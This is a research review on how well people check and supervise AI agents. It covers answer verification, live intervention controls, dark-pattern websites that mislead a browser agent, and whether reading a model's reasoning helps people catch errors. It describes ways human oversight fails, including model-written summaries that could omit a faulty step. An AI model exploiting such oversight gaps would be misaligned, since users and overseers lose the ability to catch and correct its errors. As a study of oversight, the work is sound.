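Web agents leave a different kind of evidence, because a user can go back to the pages the agent visited. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first reviewed 96 web agent runs, averaging about twelve steps each. They judged that only a quarter of the steps contained anything a user would need to check the answer, such as a search term, a filter or a price. The other steps were mostly loading pages, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned routes.

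The HANSEL system uses a language model to read the action log and the final answer and select the pages that the answer depends on. It then opens those pages as live websites and repeats the agent's searches, scrolling and filters, so that the user sees each page roughly as the agent left it. Red highlights mark the relevant parts. In one example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent has searched in Highland Park. The user can see the wrong location in the search box and, because the page is live, correct it there without reapplying the student filter or the price order.

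About 80% of the selected pages were relevant, and they included 86% of all the relevant pages. The selection therefore missed roughly one relevant page in seven, and a user can't tell from the selected pages that one is missing.

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL on 14 people, who each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They checked four answers with HANSEL and the other four with a standard chat display that linked to sources. Both displays also listed the agent's steps. Participants had to submit the correct answer, so they had to fix errors as well as find them.

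| | Standard display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on tasks answered correctly | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct answers submitted, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct answers submitted when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, the difference was 19 correct answers out of 28 compared with 17.

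Two research groups using different designs both found that people checked faster and felt more confident without clearly becoming more accurate. That makes the rise in confidence in the smaller Magentic-UI experiment more believable. But the HANSEL confidence figure is an average over all answers, so it doesn't show whether people became more confident in the errors they missed. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had carried them out correctly, the same habit that misled people using the flowchart.

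The time saved is still useful, because people may be willing to check more answers if they can check each one equally well in about three-quarters of the time. The method suits searches better than bookings, since repeating the clicks that completed a purchase could buy the same thing twice.

### Small samples and staged tasks

These experiments are too small for a finding of "no significant difference" to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 375 independent judgements of wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 54% to 64%. The final Magentic-UI experiment had 24 per display, and HANSEL had 28.

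The setup of the Magentic-UI and HANSEL experiments probably made participants more vigilant than they would be in everyday life. Their only task was to check answers, at least half of which were wrong. Research on automation suggests that people detect fewer failures when failures are rare and people have other tasks. Several participants in the final Magentic-UI experiment said they would not normally put in this much effort, especially when little was at stake.

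Other features of the experiments could have hidden a benefit. Many participants in the final Magentic-UI experiment looked up the answer themselves in the browser, so they depended much less on the trace. This would make a good display and a bad one appear equally useful. Participants were also new to displays that took some learning, and they had no personal stake in tasks such as the one about visiting an aquarium. One participant in the code study admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant.

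The agents were also weaker than current ones. HANSEL's designers analysed runs from agents that got only about 40% of their benchmark tasks right. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, and if the remaining ones are harder to spot, people will catch a smaller share of them than they did in these experiments.

Every result above concerns work the agent had already finished, except for part of the first Magentic-UI study. Stepping in while an agent is still working is a different task, which other experiments have tested.

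### What the agent never looked at

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failed agent runs, found that 72% of the traces contained something before the failure that contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. This is encouraging for human review because it suggests that traces hold a good deal of unused evidence. In the other 28% of failed runs, nothing before the failure contradicted the error, so even a perfect reader of the trace would have missed it.

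It is sometimes easy to show what an agent failed to do. One agent in HANSEL's collection named a bar near a museum in Philadelphia without visiting any page to support its answer. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to display, and that would be a clear warning. But the system deliberately discards routes that the agent abandoned, and it can't show that the agent should have visited another site as well.

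Other designs try to show the alternatives the agent considered. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a long research run into a tree of directions that the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Fourteen researchers who tried it said that it made the agent's decisions clearer and reduced their workload, but a display can feel clear without helping anyone find errors. There is some demand for this information. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants liked having an agent's work broken into steps, but one complained that the explanations left out why the agent had chosen one option over the others.

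*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that seeing alternatives changes people's judgement. It begins with a teacher who asks an agent for the price of an aquarium trip. The agent assumes that all the pupils live in the state and returns the price for residents. The teacher confirms this price on the website but faces a surcharge on arrival. Checking the agent's steps does not reveal the problem, because the agent carried them out correctly and the teacher did not know that there was another price.

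To test the idea, the researchers gave 48 people with some knowledge of statistics two questions about data, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, participants gave an estimate, saw AI-generated analysis, and then gave a new estimate. They saw a single analysis for one question, and three or nine analyses that made different but defensible choices for the other. The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result. Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 scores 0.6.

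Seeing several analyses lowered this score by 0.28 on average, and people's final estimates were closer to the middle of the range. People also spent about 138 seconds longer and reported more mental effort. Nine analyses were only modestly better than three, so a small sample of alternatives may be enough.

The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result, chosen to see whether people would follow it, and a typical analysis would mislead them less. Human experts had also worked out the alternatives in advance, whereas an agent listing its own might leave out the option it had originally failed to consider.

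People are unlikely to fill that gap themselves. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative. A participant in the earlier Magentic-UI experiment described the same difficulty with web searches. They said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have: "I can't really check that."

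## Experiments on watching and correcting an agent while it works

In the museum example, the date fell back to Friday in step five, and the agent did not confirm the booking until step seven. The family could have fixed the date between those steps if they'd had a live view and a way to step in. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the main options: the user can check the plan before work starts, confirm or refuse a step that is hard to undo, pause the agent, or take over part of the task. Some agents, including Magentic-UI, also let users change the plan partway through.

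These controls matter most when nobody can undo what the agent does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's work afterwards is not enough when the agent sends emails, moves money or changes live data and a mistake could do unacceptable harm.

Live oversight takes attention, often at short notice. If the museum agent spent ten seconds on each step, the family would have less than twenty seconds to notice the wrong date and stop the booking. Many users are doing something else by then. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their programming experiment, and one described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked.

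If the agent stops and asks for approval, the user no longer has to watch, but the agent has to wait. If the user takes five minutes to answer each request, approving all eight steps would add 40 minutes to the booking. A single pause before step seven would add only five minutes and could prevent the same mistake. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests pausing only the work that depends on the answer. While it waited, the museum agent could continue with an unrelated errand, but it should not create the calendar entry.

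### Preventing problems and correcting them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people oversaw agents on live websites. The study compared four strategies that differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as much once such an action was visible.

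Suppose, hypothetically, that agents using one strategy take 40 problematic actions in 100 tasks, and users correct ten of them. With another strategy, agents take 20 and users correct five. The second strategy halves the number of uncorrected actions, from 30 to 15, although users still correct only one in four. That is a real benefit, but it comes from preventing errors, so it isn't evidence that people can catch the ones that remain.

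Agreeing on a plan can settle a question before the agent gets it wrong. For example, a family that wanted to avoid ticket resellers could say so at the start. But the museum plan already specified Saturday, so more careful planning would not have prevented the website from changing the date later.

Chen and colleagues also found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, not just on having the right controls. This fits the museum run, where a pause button would have been on screen throughout, but there would have been no sign at step five that anyone should press it.

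The weaker result for correction is somewhat uncertain. A strategy that prevents problems leaves fewer to correct, so an experiment of this size is less likely to detect a difference in how well people correct them. No strategy was best overall in participants' own ratings.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark patterns* are website designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box ticked in advance or a confusingly worded question. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with a different dark pattern. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator, an OpenAI browser agent, on the other eight. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

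The supervision was simpler than in a real product. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work beside a text panel showing its plan. They could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement. They could not redirect the agent or take over, so the experiment tested whether people would refuse a bad action, not whether they could correct it.

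The paper reports that supervision improved avoidance on 14 of the 16 sites, but its detailed figures show that avoidance rose on ten, stayed the same on four where everyone had already avoided the trick, and fell on two. The figures also overstate the supervisors' skill. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. On the 11 it had avoided, a supervisor could usually succeed by letting the recording run.

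The other five are a better test of what the person contributed. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when doing the task alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 4 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| A confusingly worded question | 5 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 3 of 12 | 5 of 10 |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 4 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
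| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 2 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
| All five | 18 of 55 | 29 of 55 |

People did better as supervisors, but they still fell for the trick nearly half the time. Supervisors also did worst on these five sites. If Operator had paused at these points and asked, as it did in the earlier test, the person deciding would have had a roughly even chance of getting it right.

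Part of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. That avoided the dark pattern even if they had never noticed it. Someone who ended every task would get a perfect avoidance score without completing any shopping, so a fuller test would also count the useful tasks that participants stopped.

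Supervising made people less aware of the manipulation. They reported noticing none 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people looked only at what the agent had selected and missed the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A live view may therefore make it harder to notice on-screen options that the agent did not choose.

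The display took effort to follow. Eight participants said they switched between the plan and the browser and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product and asked the researchers whether that was correct.

Participants paid more attention when Operator explicitly asked for approval, for instance before placing an order, and almost always examined the action before confirming it. They were happy to leave form-filling to the agent, but wanted it to stop and let them choose when several products would do. A system that asks only before payment would ask too late for this, because the agent would already have chosen a product.

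### Correcting a spreadsheet agent one step at a time

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* tests a design that gives the user far more control. The researchers began with a simple version that paused at each step, highlighted the cells it had changed and let users correct only that step. Eight people used it to work out restocking orders for a food warehouse.

All eight participants found it useful to correct a single step, but five hesitated because they could not predict how a correction would affect later steps. Participants also could not undo a correction that made things worse. The highlighting showed which values had changed but not how the agent had calculated them. All eight wanted something like a second reviewer, because they were often unsure what to question.

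The researchers then built PISTA, an add-in for Microsoft Excel. It starts with a list of requirements that the user can edit, such as how to treat missing values. It pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of each result.

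A user who disagrees can type a correction for that step, and PISTA also suggests some. When a correction affects later steps, PISTA creates a *branch*, a second version of the task that runs from the corrected step onwards. PISTA keeps the original so the user can compare the two versions and switch between them. The user can therefore easily undo an unsuccessful correction in a spreadsheet, but can't undo a museum booking by switching versions.

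In the main study, 16 people each did one financial task with PISTA and a similar one with a version that had none of these features. That version changed the spreadsheet directly and then wrote a summary. Each task had five requirements.

| Average result | Stripped-down version | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Problems detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Length of each instruction | 27.6 words | 12.9 words |
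| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

With PISTA, participants explained more of what the agent had done and why (p = 0.015), and they found its changes easier to identify. They also gave shorter instructions because they could point to a step instead of describing the whole task again.

But their spreadsheets were hardly better. People failed to meet about half of the requirements with either version. Participants detected slightly more problems with PISTA, but that count includes problems the software pointed out, and the researchers do not report a significant difference. They conclude that users caught errors that a review at the end would have missed, but the support for this comes mostly from interviews with participants.

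Participants felt more in control and trusted PISTA more, often because they had been able to inspect each step. One said that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" as a result. The researchers think participants had earned this trust by taking part. But the success rates were 53% and 50%, so participants had little reason to check PISTA's work any less. It is also a little worrying that only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas and cell ranges, which was the best evidence of whether a step was right, while 15 used branching.

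We cannot tell from this study which feature produced which benefit, because the comparison version had neither the steps nor the controls. Participants might have understood the work just as well from a read-only list of steps, perhaps even one they read after the agent had finished.

### What controls add when people can already see the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of controls. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation, one action per step.

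He and colleagues divided participants into four groups. One group had no control over the plan or the actions. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A third could approve each action, send the agent feedback or specify the action themselves. The last group could do all of this. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan and, later, the execution. The researchers counted trust as well placed if a person trusted good work or distrusted bad work.

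Participants in every group judged correctly whether to trust the plan about 50% of the time. Three of the six original plans were good, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also score 50%. Results for individual tasks suggest that many participants did something close to this. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of judgements were right when the original plan was good, but only 3% to 27% were right when it was flawed. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

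Controlling the actions did not help participants judge when to trust the results either. Their trust was well placed in 64% to 66% of cases in all four groups, excluding tasks where a participant's edits had made the plan worse.

The controls did help with particular errors. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct final result.

| Task | No controls | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
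| Currency: the plan put two transactions in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip: the plan was good, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Alarm: the plan was good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

A control is useful only if it lets people intervene where the error occurs. In the currency task, the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed one of the two transactions. People who controlled the actions could see this happening but couldn't add the missing step. Only those who could split the step in the plan had a chance to fix it, and most of them didn't. In the trip task, editing the plan didn't help because the agent made its mistake later, when it chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

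In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan made a correct plan worse. Losses like this offset the gains elsewhere, and the overall differences between groups were not significant. Studies of error detection can easily miss these losses because they often count only the mistakes people fix, not the ones they introduce.

Most people used the controls, so their failures did not come from ignoring them. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so. They specified an action by hand 445 times and sent written feedback 254 times, perhaps because filling in the right values was easier than explaining what was wrong.

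Participants with both kinds of control reported a heavier mental load, and the researchers paid them for an extra ten minutes in a study meant to last half an hour. People who took part in a stage were also less confident about that stage, but they were no better than other participants at judging when to trust the agent's work.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model in 2025, and the payments and bookings were not real. A current agent would make fewer of these mistakes, but because more of its plans would be good, users would also have more chances to make a good plan worse.

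A Social Science Research Council primer based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory treats observation and control as separate parts of oversight, alongside knowledge of the system and timely intervention. The experiments support this separation. The spreadsheet users understood more without producing clearly better work, and He and colleagues gave people more control without improving their judgement of what to trust. But no study here varied observation and control independently, which would take four groups: one that sees only the result, one that sees the steps but can't intervene, one that can intervene but sees very little, and one with both. For now, the best-supported claim is that controls let people repair some errors, provided that they recognise the error and the control can change what went wrong.

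### Watching several agents at once

There is very little controlled evidence on whether dashboards help people correct several agents.

*AgentGUI* (2026) presents an open-source dashboard for following and steering groups of agents that work for long periods. Its user study was small, and the participants were similar to one another. A separate experiment on steering used an automated manager in place of a person and measured only how much of the work the agents completed. The paper leaves testing live steering by people, preferably with several agents, to future research.

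*ParallelPilot* (2026) describes how 14 people kept track of coding agents running in parallel. Ten arranged their screens to see every session at a glance. Five of those ten placed two to four sessions side by side on the main screen, which let them catch most status changes but made the windows so small that they easily missed details. Across arrangements, people who turned away even briefly often missed an update.

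These observations of people's habits don't show whether a dashboard would have led to fewer uncorrected errors. Even with every agent on one screen, a user can miss a silent error while looking at another agent. Someone who looks at four agents in turn, for fifteen seconds each, leaves each one unwatched for 45 seconds at a time. The museum agent would need less than half that time to go from the wrong date to a confirmed booking.

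## Experiments on people reading a model's written reasoning

In principle, a user can check a model's reasoning text as a teacher checks a pupil's sums, by going through the steps until they find one that is wrong. This can work even if the text isn't faithful, just as a teacher can find a mistake in working that the pupil copied from a friend.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) found that in March 2026 the DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral apps showed users the model's full reasoning, while the OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI apps showed only a summary.

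### Full reasoning, a summary or only the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what people gain from each version. They asked high school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam were correct. The participants knew enough to follow an argument, but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

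The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, one also saw the model's full reasoning, and one saw a summary of that reasoning. The other two saw explanations that a model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments on both sides. The last column of the table is the difference between the two columns before it. A bigger difference means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

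| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised both. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but that describes the one-sided argument better than the full reasoning.

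Suppose a better model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and people accept answers at the rates in the table. A user who saw only the answers would accept about 54 right ones and five wrong ones. With the full reasoning, the user would accept about 68 right ones and still five wrong ones. The reasoning would help the user accept more right answers, but it wouldn't help them catch the model's mistakes.

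Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. The rise for right answers is only slightly larger than that, and the two-sided explanation's advantage on wrong answers is smaller, at seven points.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI got its answer. In those cases they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly, whereas when they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. But the full reasoning did seem to help participants who said they couldn't solve a problem. They judged 59% of answers correctly with it, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer.

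*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) more strongly supports the worry about persuasion. People checked an AI's answers against a source document, and some also got an AI-written explanation. The explanation made them rely on the AI more and miss errors as a result. They didn't report trusting the explanation more than the document, but they did trust the AI that had produced the answers more. Another aid, which didn't recommend a decision, made people rely on the AI less, and they tended to trust it too little. An explanation that recommends a decision is closer to Palod's one-sided argument than to raw reasoning text, which often includes doubts and false starts.

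### Planting errors in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when a right answer is based on bad reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture of an everyday situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the action was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the majority view of human annotators and half went against it.

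The researchers also gave some participants sound reasoning and others reasoning with one of three types of error. To introduce the error, a model picked a sentence that mattered to the verdict and changed as little as possible. An omission removed a necessary step, a contradiction reversed a claim so that it clashed with an earlier one, and a hallucination added a plausible detail found in neither the picture nor the description. A model then checked that the altered text contained the intended error and no other.

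Here is how those rules would apply to an invented case. A photo shows a man carrying a parcel away from a front door, and the description says he took it from his neighbour's doorstep without asking.

| Version | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Sound | The photo shows a man carrying a parcel. It belongs to his neighbour, whom he did not ask. He therefore had no permission to take it. The act is wrong. |
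| Omission | The photo shows a man carrying a parcel. He had no permission to take it. The act is wrong. |
| Contradiction | The photo shows a man carrying a parcel. It belongs to his neighbour, whom he did not ask. He therefore had permission to take it. The act is wrong. |
| Hallucination | The photo shows a man carrying a parcel and glancing over his shoulder. It belongs to his neighbour, whom he did not ask. He therefore had no permission to take it. The act is wrong. |

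A reader can catch the contradiction by comparing two sentences, and the hallucination by looking at the photo. The omission leaves nothing on the page to compare, and anyone who has read the description will probably fill the gap without noticing it.

The results follow the same pattern. The table shows how many participants said that the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | Verdict matched the majority view | Verdict went against it |
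|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Some of the omissions participants missed may be harmless, because the skipped step may have seemed to them too obvious to mention. But omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of closed models such as GPT-4o. The newer GPT-5.2 still made some kind of error in roughly a fifth to a quarter of its chains of reasoning.

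Participants' trust depended much more on the verdict than on the reasoning. Trust correlated with agreement with the verdict at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust at an average of 3.0 for a system that reached the majority verdict using an invented detail, and 2.0 for one that reasoned soundly to the opposite verdict.

This is more reasonable than it sounds, because participants were asked whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review. Someone who thinks a verdict is morally wrong has a good reason to say no, however well argued it is. It is more worrying that leaving out a necessary step in the reasoning lowered trust only from 4.5 to 3.7 when the verdict matched the majority view.

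Park and colleagues also take the results to mean that people examine reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The table only partly supports this. People reported more errors when the verdict went against the majority view, but they also reported far more in reasoning that was sound. After subtracting these false alarms, the reporting rates for the three errors were 27, 51 and 47 points when the verdict matched the majority view, and 21, 55 and 51 when it didn't. Disagreement made people more likely to report an error, but it didn't clearly make them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

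The researchers also tested the effect of wording by adding phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt" to some of the reasoning while keeping its content the same. Error reports fell from 38% to 31% when the verdict matched the majority view and from 62% to 52% when it didn't, while trust hardly changed. Adding "perhaps" and "might" did no better than leaving the wording alone, so making models sound less sure probably won't solve the problem by itself.

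A more promising idea is to tell people what kinds of error to look for. Park and colleagues tested this only on AI judges, using the same material. When a judge was asked the same question as the human participants, whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, it caught 31% of omissions. With definitions of the three error types, it caught 79% and raised no more false alarms on sound reasoning. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises increased the share caught to 90%, but it then flagged errors in half of the sound examples. Guidance might also help people, given that the programmers missed silent defects because they never thought to test for them.

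### Long reasoning and tools for reading it

The reasoning behind a hard question can run to a hundred steps or more. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the errors in an example of such reasoning and explain what made it difficult. Several said the text was too long and had no summary. Four couldn't trace conclusions to the statements supporting them, because the model kept correcting itself and changing direction. One complained of abrupt jumps between steps. Others had to look up facts in a browser or rely on what they already knew. The users also disagreed about where to look. One started with the model's plan, another looked for key assumptions, and a third treated repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

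Unlike a pupil's finished working, a model's written reasoning can contain mistakes that the model later corrects. A reader who finds a mistake in step 20 may have to read as far as step 60 to learn whether it matters.

The researchers built a tool called ReasonDiag. It splits the reasoning into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims. It also translates each step into formal logic and uses a program to test whether the step follows from its premises.

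In the ReasonDiag example, a model has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise, so there is no error for the logic check to find. The fact check should catch the date, because Hubble was launched in 1990. ReasonDiag marks the faulty step in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on it.

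On 13 traces labelled by human annotators, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. At those rates, a trace with 20 errors would get about 52 flags, 16 of them correct. Asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence directly caught fewer errors (66%), but more of its flags were correct (43%). ReasonDiag's designers accepted more false alarms in order to catch more errors, reasoning that a user can check a list of flagged steps faster than a whole trace. That is sensible for a patient user, but someone who finds that most of the flags are wrong may soon stop looking at them.

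Sixteen people used ReasonDiag to examine two reasoning traces. One of them followed an answer about baseball statistics back to a figure that the model had first given with the words "I'm not sure" and later treated as established. A short summary could easily have included the figure without the doubt. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but nobody in the study did the same task with plain text, so we don't know whether ReasonDiag helped people find more errors.

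*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared reading a model's reasoning as plain text with viewing it in two visual layouts. Its system, ReTrace, uses a second model to divide the reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and to summarise each phase. It shows the result as nested blocks or as a timeline, and users can click through to the original text. Eighteen people each used all three formats, with a different problem each time.

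With plain text, 17 of the 18 readers correctly judged whether the model's answer was right, as did 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to show whether one display worked better than another. In one, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and most adults can work out the total faster than they can read the model's reasoning.

The pictures did make the reasoning easier to follow. Participants wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for plain text. They reported a lower workload with the blocks and found the timeline easier to use, although neither display saved significant time. One participant called the plain text "a book without chapters". Participants also estimated much more accurately how much of the reasoning the model had spent on checking, but the pictures displayed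 that share, so they only had to read it off.

Several participants were surprised by how long the model kept checking an answer it already had. That is useful to know about a model, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right. A model also wrote the phase summaries, so they could leave out a bad step.

### Whether better presentation would help

Palod and colleagues suspect that reasoning text misleads people because it looks like a human expert's working, and readers take apparent care as a sign that the answer is correct. If so, a cleaner layout could mislead people more. Felder and colleagues think the main problem is the text's form, which keeps readers from finding the useful information it contains.

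*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) measured how well people detected errors across several formats. Fifty people looked at short arithmetic, factual and logic problems. In the error-finding part, each participant got one problem in six formats, some of which contained a planted error.

| Format | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct reasoning | Preferred overall |
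|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 96% | 8% | 11 people |
| A series of smaller problems | 91% | 21% | 11 people |
| The most common result of several attempts | 73% | 13% | 0 people |
| Direct answer | 60% | 13% | 3 people |
| A plan, then the solution | 57% | 19% | 13 people |
| A general template, then the solution | 52% | 17% | 7 people |

Plain steps did best on both measures of accuracy. Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred more structured formats, but a lead of 13 people to 11 is too small to show much of a preference, and plain steps were also the most popular choice for spotting errors. The planning format is better evidence that a format's popularity is a poor guide to how accurately people read it. It was the overall favourite, yet readers located little more than half of its errors and reported errors in about a fifth of the correct versions.

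The exact ranking is uncertain because each figure rests on fewer than 50 judgements, and participants who had seen a problem in one format knew more about it when they saw it in the next. The reasoning was also only about four steps long, short enough for a reader to hold in mind. Structure may get in the way at that length but become necessary at a hundred steps. An experiment could test this by planting the same errors in short and long reasoning, with and without a structured display.

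The evidence so far suggests that reasoning text doesn't always create unearned trust. It helped Palod's participants recognise right answers, and Lim's participants found almost every error when the steps were short and plain. There is good evidence that better presentation reduces readers' effort, but much less that it helps them catch mistakes. What is shown beside the text may matter more than its layout. Park's participants saw the picture beside the reasoning, and at least half of them noticed when the text described something that wasn't in the picture. If the ticket page were shown beside the museum agent's remark that the date was already settled, readers could check the remark against it.

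## How people oversee agents in everyday work

In most of the experiments so far, participants knew they were supposed to check an AI's work. In everyday use, people decide for themselves how much of a trace to read, and they usually have other things to do. Interviews and surveys record what people say about their habits, and usage data record what they click.

### What developers do before, during and after a run

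Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report on interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work. They found four forms of oversight:

| Form | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before the user sets a task | Listing things the agent must never delete |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts the task | Drafting a plan with the agent and dividing the work into small pieces |
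| Real-time monitoring | During the run | Reading the action log and pausing the agent |
| Post hoc review | After the run | Comparing old and new code, running tests |

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never tried to read the agent's reasoning during a run, and the few who looked only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the tasks were small. On production software, developers usually gave agents jobs that took a minute or less, so they lost little by waiting for the result. Some instead took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. One developer had found that redirecting an agent halfway through didn't correct it, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

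These habits may not carry over to longer runs, where waiting until the end has worse consequences. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The other five described similar experiences, but most participants came from well-funded technology firms.

A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and the answers suggested more active oversight. 67% said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or steps, and 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during a run. But 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information, and 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring. Many evidently vary how closely they monitor agents. Agents may have needed more supervision by 2026 because people gave them longer tasks. People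 who volunteer for a survey about overseeing agents may also be unusually careful, or describe themselves that way.

When reviewing finished work, the developers in the interviews used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful stand-in for what it had done. One read the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between.
- They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
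- They skimmed code, summaries and explanations, expecting any problem to stand out.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to check its work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these practices as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can review. Each one replaces a slower check with a quicker one, so it works only if work that would fail the slower check also tends to fail the quicker one. Reviewing a plan can't reveal mistakes in carrying it out, such as the wrong date in the museum booking. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, passing tests misled many of the programmers, who were often confident about code with silent defects.

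One developer's shortcut for unfamiliar material was to give the same request to two different agents and trust the result more if they agreed. Two agents can make the same mistake, but their agreement is better evidence than a match between one agent's plan and its own report of what it did.

Developers also oversaw some tasks more closely than others. One approved production code line by line because colleagues would make decisions based on how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype built only for a demonstration.

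### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code rather than people's recollections. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

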